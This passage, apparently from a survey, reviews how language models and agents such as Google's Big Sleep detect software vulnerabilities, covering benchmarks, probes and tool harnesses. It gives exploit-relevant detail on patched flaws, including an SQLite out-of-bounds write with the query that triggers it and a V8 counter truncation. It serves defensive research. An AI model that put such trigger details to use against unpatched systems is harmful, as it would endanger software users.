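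*Graph Is the Verifier* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from much the same group, estimated how common this is using 138 vulnerable functions from a collection based on PrimeVul. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 each function with a summary of its confirmed defect and asked whether the function alone was enough for a correct verdict. The model classified 99 of them (72 percent) as needing outside evidence. In 60 percent of those cases, the evidence was in another function that the given function called, and in 19 percent it was in checks made by callers.

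By this estimate, a reader could decide more than a quarter of the functions from their own text, but Risse and colleagues found none. The two studies used different functions, and a language model made the judgments here, while Risse and colleagues used experts. A judge who already knows the defect may also find the code more conclusive than a reader who does not. The true share for PrimeVul is uncertain, but both results suggest that whether a function is vulnerable depends on context for most of its vulnerable functions.

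Missing context is probably not the whole explanation for the low scores. Liu and Gao selected PrimeVul pairs with types of flaw that a reader can detect from the function's own code, yet DeepSeek's Flash model had a net score of only 14 to 18 points on them. Some pairs may still have needed context, since the selection was by type of flaw, but it should have raised the score more if missing context were the main obstacle. Other experiments do show large gains from context. In *VulContextBench* (2026), for example, GPT-5.5 identified the flaw in 27 percent of samples from a code change alone and in 75 percent with the relevant context.

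### Why a pair is easier than a single function

A model can get a pair right without knowing whether the program is vulnerable. Suppose the developers of `greet` add a length check inside the function. Whether the old version is dangerous depends on its callers, but the new one rejects long names whoever calls it. A model that flags every function that leaves the length check to its caller would get this pair right without seeing any callers.

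This strategy can fail because the patched function may still rely on its callers in other ways. The new `greet`, for example, still depends on them to pass a valid pointer. A model that flagged every function that depends on its callers like this would flag both versions and fail the pair. This could happen often, since Risse and colleagues could make 82 of 90 supposedly secure functions dangerous by choosing the caller. It may be one reason models flag both versions so frequently. Some of those flags may point to real weaknesses that the rest of the program happens to guard against.

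### What a probe finds inside the models

Cichoń and Dmitruk tested whether a language model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it reads text, contain information that separates vulnerable functions from patched ones. They averaged each model's activations over a whole function and trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take a weighted sum of these numbers, to tell the two kinds of function apart. They tested each probe only on software projects that were not in its training data.

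They then counted how often the probe gave the vulnerable version of a pair a higher score than the patched version. Guessing would do this for 50 percent of pairs. For the six models they studied most closely, the probes ranked 81 or 82 percent of 1,000 pairs correctly. The models' own verdicts ranked 50 to 57 percent correctly, counting each tie as half correct. Ranking by the probability that a model would answer "yes" rather than "no" was correct for 45 to 55 percent.

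The 81 percent is misleading because most patches add code. The patched version was longer in 87.5 percent of pairs, so always picking the shorter function as the vulnerable one would beat every probe. Cichoń and Dmitruk therefore looked separately at the 564 pairs whose versions differed in length by less than 5 percent. Across 67 models, the median probe ranked 78 percent of these pairs correctly, compared with 64 percent for a classifier that saw only word frequencies. They conclude that a lack of usable information in the function does not explain the low scores.

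That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. On the 125 pairs in which the patch removed code, the median probe was right in only 55 percent of cases. The probes seem to have learned to recognise added fixes rather than vulnerabilities. Given the two versions of `greet`, such a probe could correctly pick the one without the length check, even with no information about the callers. The scoring relies on the assumption that exactly one of the two versions is vulnerable, which a reader cannot determine from the function alone when the vulnerability depends on context.

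Ranking functions is also easier than giving a verdict on each one, because ranking requires no cutoff score above which a function counts as vulnerable. Cichoń and Dmitruk list several checks they did not make. They did not train a probe on an untrained network of the same design, which would have shown how much of the result comes from the text rather than from what the model learned. They also did not alter the activations to see whether the verdict changed, so it is unclear whether the models use the information the probe detects.

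Cichoń and Dmitruk also did not measure how well human experts do on these pairs, so we don't know how much of the gap between the models and a perfect score a better reader could close. The probe shows that a simple classifier can often detect differences between the two versions, even when the model gives both the same verdict. This is evidence against the idea that missing context alone forces models down to chance in a pair test, but it is compatible with the claim by Risse and colleagues that a function alone is rarely enough to determine whether a program is vulnerable. Cichoń and Dmitruk write that a representative score would require pairs that a reader can judge from the function.

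### Answers with a condition attached

Risse and colleagues suggest several ways to change the task. A model could decline to answer when the function alone is not enough, but by their count it would then almost never answer. It could also be given the whole repository, or it could state the condition that would make the function vulnerable. For the TensorFlow Lite function, "unsafe if a caller passes zero" is a correct answer based on the function alone, and a reviewer can use it to check the callers.

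Liu and Böhme's method, Creed, produces answers of this kind. (Böhme is also an author of the paper with Risse.) A single prompt gives the model one function and leads it through these steps:

1. List what the code does, both in its details and as a whole.
2. Infer what the developer must have assumed at each point.
3. Judge whether each assumption is reasonable by normal security standards.
4. Work out the conditions under which it would fail.
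5. Report possible vulnerabilities, each with its cause and the conditions for exploiting it.

One of Liu and Böhme's examples is a login function from PolarLearn that returns the same error for an unknown email address and for a wrong password. The developer evidently assumed, reasonably, that this would keep attackers from finding out which addresses have accounts. But the function computes a password hash only when the account exists, which takes extra time, so an attacker can tell the two cases apart by measuring the response time. Of the five methods that Liu and Böhme compared, only Creed found this flaw.

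In another example, from PublicCMS, the assumption itself is wrong. Before cancelling a payment, the function checks that the payment belongs to the right site and is still pending, but not that it belongs to the user. Anyone on the same site could cancel someone else's payment.

A yes-or-no answer key cannot score such reports, so Liu and Böhme compare each finding with the CVE description, the commit message and the patch. A finding matches if its explanation is consistent with them. Recall is the share of known vulnerabilities with at least one matching finding. To measure the reviewer's work, they define overhead as the total number of findings divided by the number of known vulnerabilities found. An overhead of 8 means a reviewer reads eight findings for each known vulnerability found.

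The researchers tested the methods on 50 functions in ten programming languages, after confirming by hand that each contained the cause of its CVE. Every method used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and all the flaws became public after that model's training cutoff. GPT-5.4 compared the findings with the evidence, and the researchers checked every match it accepted. The table leaves out a fifth method, RepoAudit, because it covers both the flaw type and the language for only two of the 50 flaws.

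| Method | Known flaws found, of 50 | Findings | Overhead | Pairs correct, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creed | 39 | 310 | 7.9 | 33 |
| Prompt with extended thinking | 34 | 384 | 11.3 | 26 |
| Step-by-step prompt adapted from PrimeVul | 27 | 141 | 5.2 | 27 |
| VulTrial, a debate between four agents | 21 | 69 | 3.3 | 20 |

Creed found the most flaws, but its lead of five functions over the prompt with extended thinking could be luck. The debating agents in VulTrial left the reviewer many fewer findings to check but missed more than half of the flaws. When Liu and Böhme used Creed as the first agent in that debate, overhead fell to 2.8, but the combination found only 18 flaws.

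The last column is not comparable with the pair-correct rates in the previous section, because here a pair counts if the model reports the known flaw in the vulnerable version and not in the patched one, whatever else it reports. The closest earlier figure is Walker's, where Opus 4.6 met a similar standard on 25 to 29 percent of PrimeVul pairs. Sonnet 4.6 met this one on 54 percent of Liu and Böhme's pairs, even with the step-by-step prompt. Their set is quite different from PrimeVul, with hand-checked functions and mostly flaws that do not involve memory errors, so much of the difference probably comes from the functions rather than the prompts.

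Liu and Böhme also examined the first finding that Creed gave for each function. In 37 of the 50 cases, it described a real vulnerability. This was the known flaw in 23 cases and a different one in 14, of which developers had already patched 11. The other 13 findings were false alarms. In ten of them, Creed described the dangerous condition correctly, but it was prevented by a caller or a checking function elsewhere in the program, in code the model did not have access to. In the other three, Creed missed something inside the function. The function alone was therefore usually enough to identify a possible problem.

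Conditional findings would be much more work to review in a whole program. Liu and Böhme measured overhead only on functions known to contain a flaw, and Creed reported about six findings for each. In PrimeVul's test set, only about one function in 37 is vulnerable. If Creed reported as many findings for harmless functions, a reviewer would have to read roughly 300 for each known flaw it found. Most would probably describe conditions that the rest of the program rules out, but the reviewer would still have to check them against the callers.

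## How did Big Sleep find the SQLite bug?

Checking a conditional finding means reading the callers and, where possible, running the program. Google's Big Sleep agent did both in 2024, when it found an unknown flaw in the database engine SQLite. Big Sleep grew out of Naptime, the harness that Glazunov and Brand and their colleagues at Project Zero had been building since the middle of 2023. (The name is a joke about the naps they hoped to take while it worked.)

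### Naptime's tools and principles

Each of Naptime's four tools provides something a function-level prompt lacks. The code browser lets the model look up most of the information that Risse and colleagues found missing from single functions. The Python tool does calculations that language models are unreliable at, such as working out the binary form of a number or the length of a string. An input often has to get such details exactly right to trigger a memory error.

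The debugger lets the model check a variable's value instead of working it out from the source and, when an input doesn't cause a fault, see how far it got. The model can also use the reporter to end a run without a finding, which wastes only computing time, whereas a function-level test usually requires a verdict on every function.

Glazunov and Brand designed the harness around five principles:

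1. The model should have room to reason. They found that longer, more explanatory answers were consistently more accurate.
2. It should be able to interact with the program, so that it can correct a near miss.
3. It should have the specialised tools of a human researcher, in a form simple enough not to overwhelm it.
4. Software should check every proposed solution automatically and with certainty.
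5. The model should explore different hypotheses in separate runs. Glazunov and Brand had hoped that it could consider several in one run, but this turned out to be very inefficient.

Function-level tests often let a model reason at length, and some collect several answers about each function. Without an execution check, they can only take a vote among the answers, whereas Naptime can discard the runs that fail. Naptime raised scores by up to a factor of 20 on Meta's benchmark of small artificial programs.

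### Starting from recent commits

Attackers often exploit variants of flaws that developers have already patched. A developer may fix a mistake in one place but miss the same mistake elsewhere, and attackers can then learn from the published fix what to look for. Security researchers call the search for these remaining flaws variant analysis. Google Project Zero thought this suited the models of 2024 better than an open-ended search, because they could start from the concrete theory that a similar bug probably existed near a known one.

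SQLite was the Big Sleep team's first large test of the idea on real software. Team Atlanta, a competitor in an AI security contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had recently found a null-pointer bug in SQLite. The Big Sleep team wanted to see whether its agent could find something more serious.

People chose the starting points by collecting recent commits to SQLite and removing trivial changes and documentation edits by hand. They then prompted the agent with a commit's message and its diff, the list of lines added and removed, and asked it to search the current code for related problems that the commit might have left unfixed. The commits did not have to be security fixes, so the task was more open-ended than looking for variants of a known vulnerability.

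### A column numbered −1

SQLite has virtual tables, which a query can read like ordinary tables although code generates their rows. One of them, `generate_series`, produces a sequence of numbers. Its column 0 holds the numbers, and columns 1 to 3 hold the start, stop and step of the sequence.

To plan a query on a virtual table, SQLite calls a function belonging to that table and passes it the query's conditions. Each condition is a record with a field called `iColumn`, which holds the number of the column the condition concerns. A condition can also concern the rowid, a number that identifies each row. The rowid has no column number, so SQLite sets `iColumn` to −1. All code that reads `iColumn` has to handle −1 separately, because column numbers are normally zero or more.

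The function for `generate_series`, called `seriesBestIndex`, did not handle it. Simplified, the faulty part worked like this:

```c
int aIdx[7];
/* for condition number i: */
iCol = condition->iColumn - 1;     /* start, stop, step: 0, 1, 2 */
assert(iCol >= 0 && iCol <= 2);    /* debug builds only */
aIdx[iCol] = i;
```

The function subtracts 1 from the column number and uses the result as a position in the array `aIdx`. For a condition on the rowid, the column number is −1, so the position is −2 and the last line writes 8 bytes before the start of the array. In the team's tests of a release build, that memory held half of the pointer the function uses to step through the list of conditions. The write corrupted the pointer, so the function tried to read the next condition from the wrong address. The team considered this likely to be exploitable, although the effect depends on the compiler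 and its settings.

These lines do not show whether `iColumn` can be −1. The meaning of −1 is in the definition of the condition record, elsewhere in the source, and the value comes from the code that plans queries. If that code never passed on conditions about the rowid, the function would be harmless, so this is a context-dependent vulnerability.

The assertion could mislead someone who saw only the function, because it looks like the developer's assurance that the value is always between 0 and 2. A model could still correctly answer that the function is unsafe if the column number is −1. It might also have learned in training what −1 means in SQLite, which would supply context missing from the prompt.

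### From a failed test to a crash

The team published excerpts from one successful run, which used Gemini 1.5 Pro. The run started from a large commit that changed how SQLite handles conditions shared by several branches of a query on a virtual table. After reading the diff, the agent guessed that the most likely vulnerability was incorrect handling of conditions in two planning functions, `allocateIndexInfo` and `whereLoopAddVirtualOne`. It did not say what the mistake might be, and the bug it later found was in neither function.

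The agent read more of the code, adapted a test that came with the commit, and ran it in the debugger with a breakpoint set. The program stopped with an error before reaching the breakpoint because the test needed a module called `tcl`, which was missing from the team's build of SQLite. The agent recognised the problem and concluded it could use another virtual table. It searched the source for built-in ones, found several, and decided to try `generate_series` first.

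When a query uses `generate_series`, `whereLoopAddVirtualOne` leads to `seriesBestIndex`, a function that the agent's first hypothesis had not mentioned. The assertion there failed, and the program crashed. The team compared the run to how a human researcher may start with one idea, think of others along the way and reproduce a slightly different bug. Luck played a part, but the agent found the kind of bug it was looking for, a mishandled condition on a virtual table.

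The agent's explanation became precise only after the crash. The error message named the function and the condition that had failed, which left a much narrower question: how could `iCol` fall outside the range 0 to 2? The agent traced the value back to `iColumn`, noted that conditions on the rowid set it to −1, and wrote a query to test this:

```sql
SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;
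```

The query asks for the numbers from 1 to 10 and keeps only the row whose rowid is 1. Running it made the assertion fail, and the agent reported the bug and correctly explained its cause. The agent had swapped the numbers of the stop and step columns, but this made no difference. The team said the agent's summary was almost ready to send to the developers. SQLite's developers fixed the bug in early October 2024, on the day they received the report and before the faulty code appeared in an official release.

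In a function-level test, the agent would have had to decide whether the function was vulnerable when it had only a vague guess about conditions. In Big Sleep, the guess only had to be good enough to suggest which inputs to try.

### What helped the agent, and what Google left out

The commit narrowed the search to one part of a large program. The bug was only loosely related to the change, so the commit was more a hint about where to look than a pattern to match. People had already helped find the right place by choosing the commits.

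The debug build also helped, because its assertion stopped the program as soon as the column number went out of range and reported what was wrong. In a release build, the same query could have corrupted memory without such a clear message. AddressSanitizer might also have caught the bad write, but the team does not say whether the SQLite build included it.

A failed assertion does not prove that a program is vulnerable, because some broken assumptions do no harm. In Naptime's benchmark runs, for example, models crashed some programs by triggering an assertion unrelated to the intended flaw. The agent's published summary of the SQLite bug ends with the failed assertion. The analysis of how a release build would corrupt a pointer comes from the team's tests, so people seem to have done at least some of the work of showing that the crash was a security problem.

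Gemini also knew a good deal about SQLite. In some runs it used `generate_series` straight away, without searching for virtual tables. The team joked that the agent seemed to know much more about SQLite than they did, and said that working out how to trigger the bug would not have been trivial for them even after it was explained. SQLite's source and documentation are public. An agent searching a company's private code would have less prior knowledge to draw on.

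The biggest gap in the account is the number of failed runs. The team mentions other runs but doesn't say how many there were, how many commits they tried, what the experiment cost or how many false reports the agent made. The experiment shows that Gemini 1.5 Pro could find this bug with this harness, but not how often it would.

Park and Yun (2026) note in *Agentic Fuzzing* that Google has not disclosed Big Sleep's architecture either. Results from their own agent, AFuzz, give a rough idea of how often such searches succeed. Like Big Sleep, AFuzz starts from something in the project's history, in this case an old bug. It works out the root cause, looks for other code that might share it, and tests each idea by running a program. Over about a month, AFuzz worked through roughly 750 old bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and found 37 distinct new ones, about one for every 20 starting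 points. Google paid bounties for four of them as vulnerabilities. V8 is a different target and AFuzz ran on newer models, so Big Sleep's success rate on SQLite in 2024 could have been very different.

### Why had fuzzers missed it?

A one-line query triggers the bug, and SQLite is one of the most heavily fuzzed programs in the world. Fuzzers had still missed the bug, mainly because of how they were set up and used. Google's OSS-Fuzz service, which continuously fuzzes open-source projects, built SQLite without the `generate_series` extension. Another fuzzing setup contained an older version of `seriesBestIndex` that did not have the bug. A third could fuzz the same command-line program that the agent had used, but apparently few people ran that setup.

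The Big Sleep team then tried to find the bug by fuzzing that program with AFL, which changes its starting inputs at random and keeps any changed input that makes the program run new code. The starting inputs included the keywords `generate_series` and `rowid`, but AFL had not found the bug after 150 CPU-hours. Adding the keywords to AFL's dictionary, so that it could insert them whole, did not help much. The team concluded that AFL would find the bug quickly only if it started from an input very close to the one that causes the crash.

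Code coverage gave the fuzzer little help, probably because an ordinary condition on the start of a sequence runs the same faulty lines as a condition on the rowid, with only the column number changed. A fuzzer guided by coverage therefore would not favor a query that is one step away from the crash. The agent avoided this problem because it could read in the source what −1 meant.

The comparison is still weak evidence that agents are better than fuzzers. The team acknowledged that AFL is poorly suited to SQL, because most random changes to a query produce invalid text that SQLite rejects before planning anything. 150 CPU-hours is about six days on one processor core, and we don't know how much compute the agent's search used. A fuzzer built for SQLite could generate valid queries and systematically try conditions on the rowid of every virtual table. In 2024, the team thought such a target-specific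 fuzzer would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep at finding vulnerabilities.

### Big Sleep's later finds

In July 2025, Google announced that Big Sleep had found a second serious flaw in SQLite, CVE-2025-6965, which attackers were preparing to use. According to *CVE-2025-6965* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), a query with more aggregate terms, such as sums or averages, than available columns could corrupt memory. INCIBE lists the flaw's severity as 9.8 out of 10 on an older scale and 7.2 on a newer one. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-6965* rates it as important rather than critical because an attacker needs a way to make SQLite run complex, specially written queries.

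Big Sleep started this search with clues from Google's threat intelligence group. A Google spokesperson told The Record that the group had found signs of attackers preparing a zero-day, an attack on a flaw unknown to defenders, but could not identify the flaw (*Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*). The group passed the clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate it. Joyce (2025), who runs Google's threat intelligence work, wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that a person doing the agent's job would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand. Joyce called this the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability.

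If the agent did have two versions to compare, its search resembled the one in 2024, which also started from a change in the code. It was easier in one respect, since the people directing it already had good reason to think a flaw existed. It is impossible to judge how much easier, because Google would not tell The Record what the clues were, and SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reported that the company refused to give any details of how Big Sleep had foiled the attack.

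Google listed 20 more of Big Sleep's discoveries the following month, after what it described as a large-scale run. iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* reported that they affected open-source software including the Redis database, a JavaScript engine and a set of printer filters, and that their potential impact ranged from low to high. TechRadar's *Google's new AI-powered bug hunting tool finds major issues* named the multimedia software FFmpeg and the image converter ImageMagick among the affected projects. Google withheld the technical details until developers could fix the flaws.

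According to a Google statement quoted in Slashdot's *Google Says Its AI-Based Bug Hunter Found 20 Security Vulnerabilities*, the agent found and reproduced each of the 20 vulnerabilities without human help, but a human expert reviewed each one before Google reported it. The list is therefore good evidence that Big Sleep could find bugs in more than one program. It can't be used to estimate how often the agent was wrong, because Google did not publish how many reports its experts rejected.

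Big Sleep also found flaws in V8. *Google fixed Chrome flaw found by Big Sleep AI* (Paganini, 2025) reports one, fixed in August 2025, that let V8 write outside the bounds of a piece of memory. Park and Yun describe another, CVE-2025-10892, in Maglev, one of V8's compilers. Maglev stored the number of inputs to an operation in a 16-bit field, whose maximum is 65,535. A JavaScript function with enough local variables pushed the count past that limit, and Maglev kept only the lowest 16 bits, leaving a much smaller number. As in SQLite, an assertion checked for the bad value in debug builds but not in the version that users run.

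Turboshaft, another compiler in V8, contained nearly the same mistake. If a program gave an operation 66,000 inputs, Turboshaft would record only 464. A different agent, AFuzz, found this bug by starting from Big Sleep's. Naptime and Big Sleep were originally meant to find variants like this. Park and Yun infer from Google's issue tracker that Big Sleep had investigated this family of bugs in Maglev, but they do not know whether Google ever ran it on Turboshaft, so it is unclear whether Big Sleep missed this bug.

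By 2026, Google was running Big Sleep and CodeMender, another of its AI security tools, every 24 hours over all new code changes, according to the Chrome security team's *Stronger with every update* (2026). In May alone, the two tools kept more than 20 vulnerabilities, one of them critical, from reaching users. The team doesn't break that figure down by tool or give a count of false alarms. As in the SQLite search, the agents start from recent changes, but they now routinely check them before release. Google built a separate Gemini harness to search the wider Chrome codebase, so the 1,072 security bugs fixed in Chrome 149 and 150 can't all be credited to Big Sleep.

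## What changes when the same model gets context and tools?

The SQLite bug can't show how much the harness helped Gemini 1.5 Pro find it. Measuring that requires running the same model under different conditions. Several groups have done this, but most changed more than one condition at a time.

### Naptime against a plain prompt

In 2024, Glazunov and Brand compared Naptime with the plain prompt that came with CyberSecEval 2's small artificial programs. The plain prompt contained a program's whole source file, and the model had to reply with only the input string that would trigger the flaw, without writing out any reasoning. In Naptime, the same model could reason at length, calculate in Python and try inputs in a debugger, for up to 16 steps per attempt. The model could see the whole program in both setups, so missing context can't explain the difference in scores.

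One of GPT-4's plain answers shows what made the task hard. The program reads the first four bytes of its input as a number and the next four as the length of the text that follows. GPT-4 answered with four Bs and a row of As. The first four As fill the length field, where they stand for a number over a billion, so the program would look for that many characters, find a few dozen and reject the input. A working input needs the length in binary form, which a short Python script can produce.

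In the buffer-overflow tests, the model had to make a program print a score that is impossible in normal use. The table shows average results on a scale from 0 to 1, using the best of one, ten or twenty attempts.

| Buffer overflows | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, 1 attempt | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Plain prompt, 10 attempts | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
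| Plain prompt, 20 attempts | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Naptime, 10 attempts | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Repetition alone explains little of GPT-4 Turbo's improvement. Every success from the repeated plain prompts earned half credit, which required only an input with a length in a certain four-byte range. A score of 0.20 therefore means half credit on about 40 percent of the programs and full credit on none. Glazunov and Brand expected the plain prompt's score to level off at about 0.50 however often they repeated it. A single Naptime attempt can include several guesses, though, because the agent can test inputs before it reports.

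The two weaker models gained much less. Glazunov and Brand think smaller models have trouble chaining several tool calls without a mistake. The wording of the task also held them back, because neither prompt mentioned that the model had to exploit a vulnerability. When Glazunov and Brand added one sentence saying so to Naptime's prompt, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to 0.72 with 20 attempts, a bigger improvement than the model had gained from Naptime itself.

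In the other set of tests, the model had to crash a program by corrupting its memory. The table gives the results after Glazunov and Brand removed the unrelated assertion that had made some programs too easy to crash. They compiled the programs with AddressSanitizer for both kinds of prompt.

| Memory corruption, corrected | 1 plain | 20 plain | 1 Naptime | 20 Naptime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
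| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.47 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.19 | 0.39 |

With one attempt, Naptime helped GPT-4 Turbo only slightly and made Gemini 1.5 Pro a little worse. Its advantage grew with more attempts. Between 10 and 20 attempts, GPT-4 Turbo's score kept rising with Naptime but stayed the same without it. Longer attempts also helped. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score over 20 attempts rose from about 0.6 with 16 steps to 0.76 with 32.

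Even the method of detecting crashes affected the score. GPT-4 Turbo's score for one plain attempt at the same task was 0.26 with AddressSanitizer and 0.12 without it.

These results show that a model in a harness can do things it fails to do under a restrictive prompt. They don't show which part of Naptime made the difference, because it added reasoning, Python and feedback from the running program all at once. They are also weak evidence about pair tests. Every program contained a flaw, and the model had to produce an input rather than judge whether the code was vulnerable, so it could not raise a false alarm about safe code.

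### Adding the surrounding code

The obvious way to supply missing context is to paste the surrounding code into the prompt. Li and colleagues tried this in *Beyond Function-Level Analysis* with two small code models, CodeBERT and UniXcoder. They trained each model to classify functions, first from the function alone and then with its callers, the functions it calls and global variables added.

Accuracy fell for both models on all three datasets, by 0.5 to 3.2 percentage points. On PrimeVul, UniXcoder dropped from 56.7 to 54.2 percent, where guessing would get 50. This is weak evidence about current models, which are far larger. The input also had to fit into 1,024 tokens, so a long function left little room for anything else.

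Still, relevant code is easy to lose among irrelevant code. *ChainVul* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that fetches message headers. It requests memory from a second function and uses the result without checking it. If the requested size is zero, the second function returns a null pointer and the program crashes. A reader needs both functions to see the bug, but the first has 67 direct callers and callees, and only one of them, the second function, is relevant.

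Sun and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,000 vulnerabilities that supplies only the relevant code. To select that code, a language model started from the lines that the patch changed, read the CVE's references, and searched the repository until it had collected the statements that explain the flaw. In 59.7 percent of cases, it needed code that a patch-based extract did not contain. The selected code had a median length of about 2,200 tokens. Whole files or all neighbouring functions would have been 3 to 100 times as long and still left out more of the key statements than the selected code did.

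The selected code improved every model's results, by up to 16 points on pairs and up to 13 points in F1. The models were GPT-5.5, Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was tested with reasoning on and off. Sun and colleagues' scoring is stricter than PrimeVul's because a report counts only if it describes the actual cause of the flaw.

However, the selection relied on the patch and the CVE record, which don't exist for an unknown bug. Selecting the code also gives the model a hint by narrowing down which of the 67 neighbouring functions are relevant. The gain is therefore closer to an upper limit on how much context can help than to what an ordinary search would achieve.

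Li and colleagues' own method selects context without using the correct answer. GPT-4.1 summarises each caller, called function and global variable, scores its relevance, and keeps the highest-scoring ones that fit. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model then judges whether the function is vulnerable. Li and colleagues trained this model on explanations of why old versions of functions were vulnerable and patched ones safe. GPT-4.1 wrote those explanations with access to the patches and CVE records, but the test inputs included neither.

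The method reached 67.8 percent accuracy on PrimeVul, equivalent to a net score of about 36 points. Li and colleagues compare this with UniXcoder's 56.7 percent, but UniXcoder is a different and much smaller model. Their other experiments keep Qwen fixed and give a better idea of what helped:

| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on PrimeVul | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 67.8% |
| Without selecting context | 65.4% |
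| Without training on explanations | 52.5% |

Selecting the context added about 2 points, while the training added 15. The training may partly have taught the model what a fix looks like, because the explanations for patched functions describe the protection in the new code and what could go wrong without it. Cichoń and Dmitruk's probes similarly learned to recognise added checks.

### Agents that can look up callers

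An agent can fetch the code it needs instead of receiving it all at once. Yildiz, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLMs and LLM-based Agents in Practical Vulnerability Detection for Code Repositories*, tested this with 879 function pairs drawn from PrimeVul, a set they call JitVul. They ran GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini in three ways:

- with the function alone
- with up to five callers and called functions pasted in, chosen by how similar their text was to the function
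- as an agent with tools to list callers, list called functions and read any function's code

The agent therefore had access to information that the plain prompt lacked, but it could not run the program. Yildiz and colleagues also tested each set-up with an instruction to reason step by step, worked examples, or both. The table gives the percentage of pairs correct.

| | GPT-4o, function alone | GPT-4o, code pasted in | GPT-4o agent | Mini, function alone | Mini, code pasted in | Mini agent |
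|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 1.0 | 1.0 | 17.6 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 12.6 |
| Step by step | 15.0 | 18.7 | 19.1 | 3.4 | 4.9 | 16.8 |
| Examples | 4.4 | 2.4 | 18.9 | 7.6 | 7.3 | 20.2 |
| Both | 17.6 | 18.8 | 18.9 | 11.8 | 4.7 | 14.3 |

The first row alone overstates how much the tools help. GPT-4o reached the same 17.6 percent from the function alone when the prompt included examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning. Most of the agent's advantage disappears once the plain prompt also lets the model reason. The smaller model kept more of an advantage as an agent, between 2.5 and 13 points.

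Even that may not mean the agents were better at telling the versions apart. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o had an F1 of 66. A model that flagged about 97 percent of functions at random would get the same score, but would get only 3 percent of pairs right. As an agent, GPT-4o had an F1 of 58. A model would get that score by flagging about 68 percent of functions at random, and would get 22 percent of pairs right, more than the agent did.

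Yildiz and colleagues also report that reversed pairs usually became more common as the pair-correct rate rose, and that precision stayed around 50 percent for every method. Because the set has equal numbers of vulnerable and patched functions, this means that every method flagged both kinds about equally often. The net scores must therefore have been close to zero, including those of the agents. The agents gave different verdicts on the two versions more often, but when they did, they were wrong almost as often as they were right.

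One of the published transcripts comes from a function that opens a capture device named in a network message. The old version accepted any name, and the patch made it refuse web addresses. With the basic prompt, GPT-4o reported the same non-existent buffer overflow in both versions. The agent read the caller and got both verdicts right, but it cited general concerns about input validation and buffers when it flagged the old version. When it cleared the patched version, it mentioned the new check for web addresses, which is inside the function and was visible without tools.

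Later models do about as well on these pairs without tools. On 200 JitVul pairs, Cichoń and Dmitruk found pair-correct rates of 9 to 23 percent for their seven large models, which saw only the function. Claude Opus 4.8 got 12 percent and GPT-5.2 got 9 percent, both lower than the 2025 GPT-4o agent's score.

### A contract written from the patch

The 64.4 percent that Phoenix scored on PrimeVul would be a much larger gain than any of these. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Security Is Relative*, describe how it works. Phoenix makes three calls to small open models:

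1. The first model receives both versions of a function, the CVE description and the commit message. It cuts the code down to the lines around the patch.
2. The second writes a contract, a short list of rules that the patched code satisfies and the old code breaks.
3. The third receives one version at a time with the contract, and decides whether the code complies.

Wang and Huang argue that the design doesn't leak the answer, since the third model never sees the two versions together. They also point out that other methods use the same pairs. But those methods use a pair only to score the verdicts, while Phoenix uses it to write the rule that decides them. If a patch adds a length check, for example, the contract can require that check.

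Wang and Huang suggest that in practice contracts could come from a project's existing tests or from security auditors. That would be a fair use of the method, but these contracts would be much less specific, because nobody can tailor a rule to a flaw they haven't found yet.

The experiment still measures how much it helps to know what to look for. The same 9-billion-parameter judge got 85 of 427 pairs right (19.9 percent) without the contract and 275 right with it. Even without the contract, the judge had some help from the patch, because it still saw only the lines selected in the first step.

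Small models are evidently far better at checking a stated condition than at working out which condition matters, but they still make mistakes when checking. Phoenix's judge missed 60 vulnerable functions, and in 44 of them it confidently labeled the code compliant. In one PHP function, a loop ran as long as an unsigned number was at least zero, which is always true, but the judge accepted the check because it was present.

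Wang and Huang also found that a function from the Ruby interpreter mruby appears twice in PrimeVul's test pairs with identical code. It is the patched version in one pair, because it contains the fix for one CVE, and the vulnerable version in the other, because it still has a different flaw. A function-only detector that always gives the same verdict on the same code has to fail one of the two pairs.

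Results that Wang and Huang collected for GPT-4o on PrimeVul's 435 pairs allow a fairer comparison of methods. A step-by-step prompt got 40 pairs right, while VulTrial's four-agent debate got 81. Based on the published precision and recall, the net score rose from roughly 2 points to 7. Arranging several calls as a debate helped somewhat, even without a contract made from the patch.

### One FreeBSD bug before and after its patch

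In April 2026, the security company AISLE tested some of the same models in a single call and in a multi-stage pipeline. Both tests used a flaw that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found in the FreeBSD operating system. The vulnerable function resembles `greet`. It sets aside 128 bytes, fills part of them with a header, and then copies in up to 400 bytes of credentials from a network message. The old version doesn't check that the credentials fit.

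Fort first reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that eight out of eight small models had found the flaw in a single call. But besides the function, the prompt included an explanation that the code handles credentials from the network and that their length comes from the incoming packet. The missing check is dangerous because of these details, which a model would have to guess in an ordinary function-level test.

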